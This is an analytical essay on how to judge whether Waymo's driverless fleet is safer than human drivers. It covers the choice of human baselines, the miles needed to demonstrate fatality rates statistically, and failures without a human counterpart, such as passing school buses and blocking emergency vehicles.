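All these comparisons use people as they actually drive, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh told Claims Journal (2026) that Waymo's cars don't get drunk or distracted and, as far as the researchers know, don't speed. This may explain much of the difference.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues that the average driver is too low a standard, and that collision counts leave out harms such as blocking emergency vehicles and parking in bike lanes. Teoh and colleagues agree that having fewer crashes than people does not by itself make a fleet "safe." They accept comparing machines with either how people drive or how well a person could drive.

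The obvious stricter baseline is a sober, attentive driver, but that driver's crash rate is hard to calculate. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive drunk without crashing. As Scanlon and colleagues explain, the researcher Noah Goodall instead used studies that recorded ordinary people's driving to estimate how crash risk differs between driving in general and "sober, rested, attentive, and cautious" driving, and then adjusted the overall crash rate to match.

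Another stricter baseline is a person in a newer car, which usually has better safety technology. When the larger insurance study compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reduction in property claims shrank from 88 to 86 percent, and the reduction in injury claims from 92 to 90 percent. These changes are small because Waymo's reductions were so large to begin with, but the difference between newer and average human-driven cars is substantial. Waymo has 12 percent as many property claims as the average car and 14 percent as many as newer ones, so newer cars have about 14 percent fewer property claims than average.

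A smaller margin is more easily lost. The table shows the IIHS results recalculated using the 14 percent figure for newer cars and assuming, for illustration, that careful drivers crash 30 percent less than average, as in the earlier example.

| Human baseline | Waymo in all four cities | Waymo in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 68% lower | 35% lower |
| Average driver in a newer car | 63% lower | 24% lower |
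| Careful driver | 55% lower | 7% lower |
| Careful driver in a newer car | 48% lower | 8% higher |

The last row may be too strict. If careful people are more likely to own newer cars, the calculation counts some of their advantage twice. The San Francisco column also uses a baseline that is probably too low. Still, across all four cities, Waymo has a much lower crash rate than every driver in the table, and careful drivers would have to crash 68 percent less than average to match it.

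Professional drivers are a natural comparison for a taxi service. UMTRI's *groundbreaking new approach to generating human driver benchmarks* (2023) describes a University of Michigan study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, restricted to the kind of driving Cruise planned to do there. In its *human ridehail crash rate benchmark*, Cruise assumed that the average driver is mainly responsible for half of their crashes, which gave a rate of about 32 such crashes per million miles. Counting all crashes, the rate is about 65, or 27 times the human rate that IIHS used for the San Francisco area.

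The ride-hail baseline covers dense streets and includes minor crashes that never reach police records, so ride-hail drivers are not actually 27 times as dangerous as other drivers in the area. If every report counted, Waymo would have 7.4 crashes per million miles, which is 83 percent above the IIHS baseline for the four cities but almost 90 percent below the ride-hail baseline. A company could make a mediocre fleet look excellent by using stricter criteria for what counts as a crash for its own vehicles than for human drivers.

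The most demanding baseline is a computer model of a driver. Waymo's model driver is never impaired and always has their eyes on the developing conflict. Engineers recreate a dangerous situation in simulation, let the model driver brake or swerve, and check whether the model driver does better than the car's software. The UN rules on automated lane keeping use a similar model to decide which collisions a system must prevent.

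Such a model can show how well a driver would respond once a conflict has begun, but not how often a careful driver would get into one. A careful driver slows down near a school, for example, and so may never have to brake hard for a child. The model therefore cannot produce a crash rate, such as 4.06 per million miles, to include in the table.

The right baseline depends on the decision. The net safety test compares what happens with the machines to what would happen without them, so its baseline should be the drivers the machines replace, who may not be average. If robotaxis mostly carry people who would otherwise have driven home drunk from bars, the average driver is too strict a baseline. That baseline is far too lenient if they mostly replace bus trips, because public transit is much safer than driving. None of the studies recorded how passengers would otherwise have traveled.

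A model of an attentive driver is more useful than any average of human drivers for judging accountability for a single crash. A family that has lost someone wants to know whether an attentive driver would have stopped in time, and a simulation of the crash can help answer that. If the modeled driver would have stopped, the company should explain why its car didn't, even if its cars crash far less than people do.

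### Why the record covers one company

The evidence so far supports a conclusion only about Waymo, because the federal order does not require companies to report mileage. Scanlon and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that only their employer, Waymo, had published enough data for a rigorous analysis.

Without mileage, the other companies' crash counts are almost impossible to interpret. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that a person might have reported to the police. If Cruise had driven 10 million miles, its rate would be 4.1 per million, about the same as the human average, but if it had driven 5 million, its rate would be twice as high. IIHS could not calculate a rate for Cruise or for the robotaxi company Zoox, which had 10 crashes that a person might have reported, none of them listed as driverless in the reports.

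State records supply a little of the missing data. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) combined crash reports with mileage that companies had given to California regulators, and used Uber drivers in San Francisco as a baseline. But Waymo had reported only about one million driverless miles from its pilot service, and Cruise about three-quarters of a million from its pilot and commercial services. The clearest result was that automated cars with a human safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers, which is little evidence of how the cars perform without a safety driver.

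Another approach is to compare the kinds of crashes instead of their rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files federal reports. The method needs no mileage data and can show, for example, that a smaller share of a fleet's crashes happen at intersections than of human drivers' crashes. But a fleet that had every kind of crash twice as often as human drivers would have the same mix of crashes, so the method would not detect the difference.

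Teoh and colleagues want the government to require companies to report mileage by month and location, separately for cars with and without a human supervisor. They also want it to mark one main report for each crash and to stop companies from redacting whole descriptions. Reading every description of 977 incidents by hand took a great deal of work, and they don't think this can continue as fleets grow. The 2025 amendment already helps by raising the damage threshold for reports, although companies are still more likely than people to report a crash above it.

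Until companies have to publish mileage, a regulator can hold them accountable for single crashes more easily than it can judge their net safety. It can investigate any crash that Zoox reports and ask the company to explain and correct the cause, but it cannot tell from the federal data whether the fleet as a whole crashes more or less than the human drivers it replaces.

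## Showing that rare failures are rare

Waymo publishes enough data to compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers, but the imaginary city's choice was about deaths. Human drivers kill so few people per mile that a fleet has to travel an enormous distance before its record shows how deadly it is.

### Driving without killing anyone

Suppose a self-driving fleet kills people at a constant rate per mile and each death is independent of the others. The chance that it drives n miles without killing anyone is then e^(−rate × n). If human drivers kill one person per 100 million miles, an equally deadly fleet has a 37 percent chance of driving that far without a death. A clean record over that distance is therefore weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

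A regulator who wants 95 percent confidence needs a distance over which a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives this formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

miles needed = −ln(1 − confidence) ÷ benchmark rate

For 95 percent confidence, the numerator is about 3, so the fleet has to drive, without killing anyone, the distance in which human drivers kill three people on average.

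The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. Using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The fleet would need about 420 million miles if the regulator wanted 99 percent confidence, but only 64 million at the 50 percent that carmakers sometimes use for components.

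A large fleet will eventually kill someone, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far it must drive to estimate its death rate to within 20 percent. The precision depends on the number of deaths, and this estimate requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96. At the human death rate, a fleet would have that many deaths in 8.8 billion miles.

They then asked how far a fleet that really is 20 percent less deadly than people must drive to show it. This depends on statistical power, which is the chance that a study will detect a difference that exists. The formula is

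miles needed = fleet rate × ((1.645 + z) ÷ (human rate − fleet rate))²

where 1.645 corresponds to 95 percent confidence and z to the power. With z at 0, the answer is about 5 billion miles, but the power is only 50 percent, so half of all such studies would miss the improvement. Raising the power to 80 percent (z = 0.842) takes more than 11 billion miles.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
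|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it matches the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The later journal version, *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), reaches the same general conclusion, that the required distances range from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. Other researchers do not always quote the same RAND figure for the distance needed to show a 20 percent improvement. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, gives 5 billion miles, which is the figure at 50 percent statistical power.

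The distance grows quickly as the improvement shrinks. By the same formula, a fleet that is 10 percent safer than people, the level at which RAND's early policy would put cars on sale, would need to drive about 51 billion miles to show it. For a 5 percent improvement, Kalra and Paddock give 215 billion. They suggest that a regulator could lower the requirement by testing only whether the fleet is at worst slightly more deadly than people. If the regulator would tolerate a fatality rate 20 percent above the human one and the fleet's actual rate is 20 percent below it, 2.8 billion miles are enough.

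Young correctly objects that the formula uses a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. For a fleet that is 80 percent less deadly than people, the formula gives about 180 million miles, which is impossible because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million. Young uses an exact method and concludes, more hopefully, that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China typically need only millions of miles. But this seems to be mainly because Young set a different goal, a fleet with almost no fatal crashes. For a 20 percent improvement, the exact method makes little difference, because an 11-billion-mile study would include about 99 deaths, enough for the approximation to work well. Young also found that a fleet in Sweden would need 1.9 billion miles, since Swedish drivers already have so few fatal crashes.

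### Waymo's fatal crashes

Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo put the 2024 US rate at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. This is higher than the rate Kalra and Paddock used, so a fleet with no deaths needs slightly fewer miles to pass the test, about 250 million. A fleet that has killed people has to drive further, until a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of causing so few deaths over the same distance.

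| Deaths so far | Deaths expected from human drivers over the required distance | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 646 million |

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so they would have passed if none had been in a fatal crash. They would have fallen just short against the 2025 rate of 1.10, which requires 272 million miles.

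But driverless Waymo cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by then. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* reports that in January 2025 a Tesla going about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and a man died. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a parking lot, was thrown in front of another car, and died. There may have been other fatal crashes, but probably not many, because Waymo counted only about three crashes with a serious injury or a death over the whole distance. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a later death in Dallas in August 2026, after the mileage count ended.

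With two fatal crashes, Waymo needs 525 million miles to show that its rate is below 1.20 per 100 million miles, and it has driven about half of that. Its observed rate is well below that, at 0.74, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 525 million in the fall of 2027. But if fatal crashes continued at the same rate, there would be about two more by then, and four crashes would raise the requirement to about 763 million miles.

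The Waymo cars do not appear to have caused either death, but an analyst still has to count both crashes because the human rate also includes deaths in crashes where some of the drivers did nothing wrong.

This comparison also mixes units, because the national figure counts deaths and the Waymo figure counts involvements, meaning the times one of its cars was in a fatal crash. If the average fatal crash kills 1.1 people and involves 1.5 vehicles, the human rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles corresponds to about 1.64 involvements. A fleet with two fatal crashes would then need 385 million miles instead of 525 million, and Waymo would still fall short of that.

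The national average is also the wrong benchmark for city streets. It includes fast rural roads, freeways, and motorcycles, and motorcycles have a death rate per mile about 20 times the overall rate. Kalra and Paddock point out that leaving motorcycles out would lower the human rate and so increase the miles a fleet needs. Human drivers' crash rates also vary by city. Waymo estimates 0.39 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. If the right benchmark for deaths were half the national rate, every distance in the table would double.

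Waymo's comparison might leave out some deaths. Police data include only vehicles that made contact, so Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in a lane just past the entrance ramp. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain, but the comparison would have excluded the crash even if they had died.

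### Changing software and new cities

These calculations use the Poisson model, a standard way to describe rare events. The model assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). Neither assumption fits a robotaxi fleet very well.

The failure rate changes whenever engineers change the software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), which considers how insurers should price cover for automated cars, treats each release as a sudden change in the risk. Insurers can learn from last year's claims about human drivers because that population changes only gradually, but Waymo's software in mid-2024 was different from its software a year earlier.

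Suppose Waymo had divided its 271 million miles evenly among ten releases. If the newest had caused no deaths in its 27 million miles, its true death rate could still be as high as 11 per 100 million miles, about nine times the national rate. A release with a rate of 6, five times as deadly as human drivers, would have a 20 percent chance of causing no deaths over that distance.

Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, and argues that dividing them would leave too little data for statistical tests. It points out that studies of automatic braking often combine systems from several manufacturers. Combining releases is reasonable for estimating how much harm the fleet has prevented so far. But a regulator has to decide about future software, which Waymo assesses by testing each candidate release separately. If most releases are improvements, the combined record makes the current software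 look worse than it is. It could also hide one bad release among several good ones.

Expanding to new places or driving conditions causes a similar problem. Waymo has driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Even if none of them included a fatal crash, those miles alone could not rule out a death rate of 35 per 100 million. To reach a tighter bound, an analyst has to assume that data from Phoenix or San Francisco helps predict safety in Atlanta. That may be true for ordinary traffic, but none of the cities in Waymo's data has much snow, so the data is nearly useless for predicting how the cars would drive in a Boston winter. Jang notes that a new city is not a random draw from the cities where a fleet already operates.

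### Flaws that the whole fleet shares

Human drivers in different parts of a city usually make their mistakes independently, but the cars in a robotaxi fleet all run the same driving software and may fail in the same way on the same day. In April 2026, for instance, Baidu's robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan at once.

Deaths that share a cause give less information about the death rate than the same number of independent deaths. Kalra and Paddock's method requires 96 independent deaths to estimate a rate to within 20 percent. If each underlying fault kills four people before engineers find it, 96 deaths come from only 24 faults, and the margin of error doubles to 40 percent. Reducing it to 20 percent again would take four times the driving, about 35 billion miles.

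The effect is worse if the shared fault is rare but severe. A fleet might drive a billion miles a year, with ordinary, independent failures killing an average of five people. Each year there might also be a 10 percent chance that a faulty update or an untested condition kills 100 people at once. The fleet would then kill an average of 15 people a year, or 1.5 per 100 million miles. That is a higher rate than for human drivers, so the fleet would fail the net safety test.

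In nine years out of ten, however, the fleet would have only about five deaths and appear less than half as deadly as human drivers. It would have a 35 percent chance of going ten years without the disaster. By then it would have driven ten billion miles with about 50 deaths, and the usual formula would give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. Analysts would wrongly be confident that the fleet was far safer than human drivers. More driving would correct this mistake only if it lasted long enough to include the disaster, so engineers have to look for the fault directly.

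### Less severe crashes as a proxy

Analysts count injuries because deaths are so rare. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, showing a 20 percent reduction in injuries takes 161 million miles of driving, compared with 11 billion for deaths. A regulator who uses injuries to judge deaths has to assume that fatal crashes fall in proportion to injury crashes.

For Waymo, this assumption has some room for error. Its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so each of those crashes would have to be 5.6 times as likely to kill someone before Waymo's death rate matched the human one. The reduction in crashes with serious injuries is even larger, which suggests that Waymo's injury crashes are less severe than those of human drivers. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them,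 another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which is usually one of the less dangerous kinds of crash.

Waymo cars were involved in two fatal crashes in 271 million miles, and in both, someone had hit the Waymo car from behind. If deaths had fallen as much as injury crashes, the national rate would imply 0.6 to 0.8 fatal crashes over that distance, depending on the unit. The probability of two or more happening by chance would still be between one in eight and one in five. So the two crashes do not refute the assumption that deaths fell as much as injury crashes, but the record so far is not enough to confirm it.

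The assumption is riskier for an unfamiliar fleet. A car that avoids most minor collisions but does not recognize a person lying in the road could have a low injury rate but a high death rate. Analysts have decades of data on how often injury crashes involving human drivers are fatal, but no such data on a new kind of failure.

### Simulating the dangerous moments

Most miles are uneventful, so most of a road test reveals little about how the software handles danger. With a technique called importance sampling, engineers can make dangerous moments more common in a simulation and then correct for the change. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the software crashes in one of every 1,000 cut-ins. On the road, it would have one of these crashes every 10 million miles. If the simulator stages the cut-in 1,000 times as often, a crash happens every 10,000 simulated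 miles, and engineers count each one as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is still correct on average but takes far less driving.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system. They simulated city traffic using models of human behavior built from real driving data. The simulated car crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found, without looking for it, that the car could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly. They reported the fault to the developers, who fixed it.

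This result was convincing because the software was so bad. Even if the simulator had been wrong by a factor of ten, Autoware.Universe would still have been about 100 times as dangerous as a human driver. To show that a good system is 20 percent safer than human drivers, the simulator would have to be accurate to well within 20 percent, and engineers could check that only against real crashes. Importance sampling also cannot produce events that the simulator does not contain. If nobody has modeled a child on a sled, simulating more cut-ins will not show how the car reacts to such a child.

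Scenario-based testing is more like a driving exam. Liu and colleagues also tested the software in 14 situations, such as obeying a traffic signal or reacting when another car cuts in. They generated easier and harder versions of each, and rated the difficulty of a cut-in by comparing how hard the car would have to brake with how hard people brake in real cut-ins. The paper says in one place that the software passed six of the 14 situations and in another that it passed eight.

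Passing the exam would not show that failures are rare, although failing it is strong evidence against deployment. The researchers ran each test case three times and counted it as passed if there was no collision. For software that can behave differently each time, three runs without a collision rule out only a failure probability above 63 percent, by the same reasoning as the bound for miles without a death. The 14 situations represent 71.5 percent of crashes on the kind of urban roads they simulated, so the tests could miss the other 28.5 percent, along with any type of crash that people don't have.

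Waymo's researchers have used simulation to study deaths directly, by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and putting their software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that it would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. In the imaginary city, such a study could help estimate the 55 deaths that the machines prevent, but it would miss all 15 that they newly cause, because human drivers don't have those crashes and so researchers can't reconstruct them.

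### When developers may stop testing

ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise when nothing has broken, such as a sensor misreading a scene. Under the standard, developers set a limit on the remaining risk, then a test target that shows they have met it. Once they reach the target without too many failures, they have grounds to stop testing. They may use a positive risk balance as one of the criteria for setting the limit.

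Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example, an automatic emergency brake that sometimes activates for no reason. The developer requires that this happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Traffic statistics give the average distance between such collisions, and a safety factor can make the limit stricter. If people caused one rear-end collision per million miles and the developer added no safety factor, the brake would have to go about 3 million miles without a false activation to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets the limit. This calculation uses the zero-failure bound, so it also assumes a constant failure rate and independent failures.

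The target is practical because the benchmark event is fairly common. For an automated driving system and a benchmark of deaths, the same method again requires hundreds of millions of miles. A draft of the later standard TS 5083 suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems. Betschinske and colleagues note that the target would not be feasible for higher levels of automation if developers derived it as they do for Level 2. The draft's suggestion therefore cannot rest on the statistical argument alone.

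They also reviewed the methods researchers have proposed for reducing road testing. All had missing steps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. This negative result is more credible because the automotive supplier Continental, which funded the work, would have benefited from a substitute.

### Combining earlier evidence with miles driven

Bayesian methods let a regulator use what engineers learned before the road test. The regulator starts with a prior, a judgment of how likely each possible death rate is, and updates it as the fleet drives. One simple kind of prior works like a credit of miles driven without a death. Engineers who expect 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles start with a credit of 200 million miles, and a skeptic who expects 2 deaths starts with 50 million. Each becomes 95 percent sure that the fleet is less deadly than human drivers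 when the credit and the actual death-free miles total 250 million, so the engineers need 50 million death-free miles and the skeptic needs 200 million.

The method shows where the confidence comes from, but it does not specify who should set the credit. A company's engineers know the most about the system and also have the most to gain from a generous prior. A regulator could have independent assessors set the credit, although they would still have to decide how many miles a simulation or a track test should count for.

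Jang uses a more elaborate version to share evidence between cities. Each city's estimate is a weighted average of its own record and a prediction based on the other cities. In a test on 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, a city's own record got a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46. Sharing evidence predicted crashes much better than treating each city separately. But with a common default prior, the predictions for new cities ranged over several orders of magnitude, so Jang chose a narrower prior. The model also includes a measure of how similar two cities are, and Jang calculates that detecting whether this measure helps would take data from about twelve cities.

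Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the limits of this approach in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered systems such as aircraft flight controls, which must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours. Demonstrating that with 95 percent confidence would take a single system some 340,000 years of running without failure. They showed that someone who starts with almost no opinion about a system and sees it run for a certain time without failing should give only even odds that it will run that long again without failing. A person can be highly confident of extreme reliability after a feasible test only if they were highly confident before it. Littlewood and Strigini also examined other evidence, including experience with similar systems and backup software written by a separate team, and argued that none of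 it was strong enough to justify the confidence required.

By this reasoning, a regulator with no prior opinion who sees a fleet complete 250 million miles without a death can be 95 percent sure only that the next 13 million will be free of deaths. Waymo drives that far in less than a month. The problem is less severe for cars than for aircraft. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, human drivers kill about three people per 10 million hours, which is 300 times as often as the aircraft limit allows. A large fleet can gather enough evidence to meet the human benchmark within a few years, but only by driving among the public.

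### Evidence that requires deployment

Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that when a technology first reaches the road, estimates of its safety depend entirely on testing. Evidence of whether a fleet reduces deaths comes from its use, so a regulator who demanded that evidence before allowing any use would never get it. Strictly speaking, no new fleet can pass the net safety test in advance. The German rule partly avoids this problem because it relies on a forecast, but a regulator still has to decide which forecasts to believe.

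Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, along with regulations that officials plan from the start to revise as they learn more. A pilot limits the harm from a wrong forecast. Over 250 million miles, human drivers would kill three people on average, and a fleet twice as deadly would kill six. Officials could stop that fleet after three extra deaths, before it spread to the rest of the country. But the pilot would put local residents at risk, while much of the benefit of the knowledge would go to people elsewhere. The residents would have a complaint similar to that of the 80-year-old asked to bear the risks of an early launch.

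Officials also do not have to wait for all six deaths. A fleet twice as deadly as human drivers would kill someone every 42 million miles on average, and a careful investigation of the first death might find a fault that would take years to show up in the statistics. In a fleet's early years, findings from single crashes may therefore predict its future death rate better than the number of deaths so far.

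## Failures that human drivers do not make

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, drove into closed freeway lanes, blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting and stalled across San Francisco during a power cut. These are novel failures, which human drivers either do not make or make so differently that there is no comparable human rate. Comparisons with human drivers count crashes, so almost none of these incidents affect them.

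A failure can be novel because a familiar harm has an unfamiliar cause, because nobody has measured the harm for human drivers, or because one flaw affects a whole fleet at once. Some incidents are novel for more than one of these reasons.

### A familiar harm with an unfamiliar cause

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. People usually break this law because they are impatient or not paying attention. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars broke it because of a feature meant to keep them out of other vehicles' way.

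Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A version released in August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. Cars running it sometimes stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. A car hitting a child is a familiar danger, but a human driver is unlikely to cause it by trying to get out of the bus's way.

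The first known case was on September 22, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a school bus whose stop arm was still out. In October, engineers analyzed a rise in such events and found the cause. They repaired all 3,067 cars with an update between November 5 and 17, and Waymo filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The cars kept passing buses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot enforce safety rules, is examining a January 12, 2026 incident in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered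 "No," and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The November update dealt with a different cause, so it may have worked as intended without preventing this incident.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 of the cars to check whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That comparison makes the repair look worse than it was, because the faulty version was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair, while the period after it covered most of a year.

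Local counts suggest that the violations became less frequent but did not stop. The Austin school district had documented 19 by November 2025. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports a total of 24 by mid-January. In the spring, The Austin Chronicle reported 25 or more citations. Outsiders cannot calculate how much the rate fell because the total number of incidents is confidential in NHTSA's filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March, but schools were closed for part of that time.

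### A harm with no human rate

Just after 2 a.m. on March 1, 2026, an ambulance was on its way to a mass shooting in Austin when a Waymo car trying to make a U-turn stopped sideways in the street in front of it. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) describes how a police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, then took over the controls and drove it into a parking garage. The ambulance found another route.

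A few minutes later, firefighters found four or five Waymo cars stacked up at a nearby intersection, with ambulances waiting behind them. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars through, but the cars stayed put through several cycles of the traffic light and moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote staff. City officials told a hearing that the first blockage did not affect patient care. They had expected Waymo to keep its cars about 1,000 feet from the emergency, but the area it closed off was much smaller.

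Crews had complained about similar behavior for years. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) counts about 50 reports of interference that the city's fire department had written by August of that year. In October 2025, a Waymo car entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water, according to the Chronicle. Since 2023, Austin police had noticed that automated cars struggled to follow officers' hand signals.

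In a July letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. It rejected the claim that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the problem a "functional insufficiency," an engineering term for a design that falls short even though nothing has broken. The letter asked developers to fix the problem but did not order a particular repair.

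Human drivers block ambulances too, and can be fined or jailed for it. But an officer can shout at them or wave them on, and most will move. The closest human equivalent to an unresponsive robotaxi may be a double-parked car whose driver has left. Nobody knows how often such cars delay ambulances, or for how long.

### Why the human figures are missing

Crash databases record only crashes, so they leave out drivers who pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone or hold up a fire engine for a minute.

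Cities have started to log these events for robotaxis but not for human drivers. Austin's public dashboard for automated vehicles listed 248 incidents by the spring of 2026. It includes only reported incidents, and officials do not verify the reports. Without a matching count for human drivers, even a perfect count would not show whether robotaxis were worse.

Analysts also need to measure school-bus violations per stopped bus encountered, not per mile driven. A fleet that works mostly at night meets few school buses, so it could have a very low violation rate per mile even if it illegally passed half the stopped buses it met.

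Waymo's chief safety officer is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass buses, but the recall report does not give the figures. The claim could well be true. On January 12, five human drivers passed the same bus that the Waymo car did, four of them before it. Billy Riggs, a researcher who looked into the Austin cases, told KQED that Waymo's cars were not entirely at fault in all of them (*Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*).

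Data from one bus can't establish how often drivers illegally pass stopped school buses, but a school district could calculate that rate cheaply. Some buses already have cameras that film the cars passing them. If the district also counted the cars that stopped, it could calculate the share of human drivers who break the law and compare it with the share for Waymo. Ambulance delays would be harder to measure because crews would have to record every vehicle that held them up. NHTSA is working on tests of how automated cars behave in such situations, but a car's passing a test would not show how human drivers would have done.

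### One flaw across many cars

On April 19, 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. One had done the same eight days earlier. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognized and responded to closures. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way.

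If seven human drivers had done this on one day, investigators would probably have suspected a problem with the cones, but when all seven cars run the same software, a software fault is an obvious possibility. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Waymo suspended freeway service, recalled 3,871 cars in June and had updated them all by June 29. The new software recognizes construction zones better and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one.

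Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reports that the incidents caused no deaths or injuries and that Waymo announced the return of freeway service in late July. As with the school buses, the first repair was too narrow. The changes Waymo made after April dealt with closures, and in May its cars entered construction zones another way.

The San Francisco power cut affected far more cars. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, according to a Waymo statement in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). But the cars sent so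 many requests at once that the remote staff fell behind.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes each, a total of at least 53 hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. Waymo later told state regulators that its stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances." According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), the surge in requests also delayed answers on the hotline that first responders use to get a car moved.

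It is sensible for a single car at a dark intersection to ask for confirmation. The requests became a problem only because hundreds of cars shared the same rule and the same staff. Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking one another, and Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, suggests that clearing them may be difficult if the company treats each car as independent of the others. Even a thorough test of single cars would have missed this. Waymo apologized for the disruption, but according to Barmann, stalled cars probably contributed again to heavy congestion on July 4.

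### How little the total changes

Suppose a fleet kills 0.5 people per 100 million miles, and engineers then introduce a flaw that kills one more person every 500 million miles. The fleet's rate rises by 0.2 to 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is still well below the national rate of 1.20, so the fleet passes the net safety test. It would pass with three such flaws and fail with four.

The flaw would also take a long time to show up. Over Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, it would have had a 58 percent chance of killing nobody, and a single death would not noticeably change the statistics.

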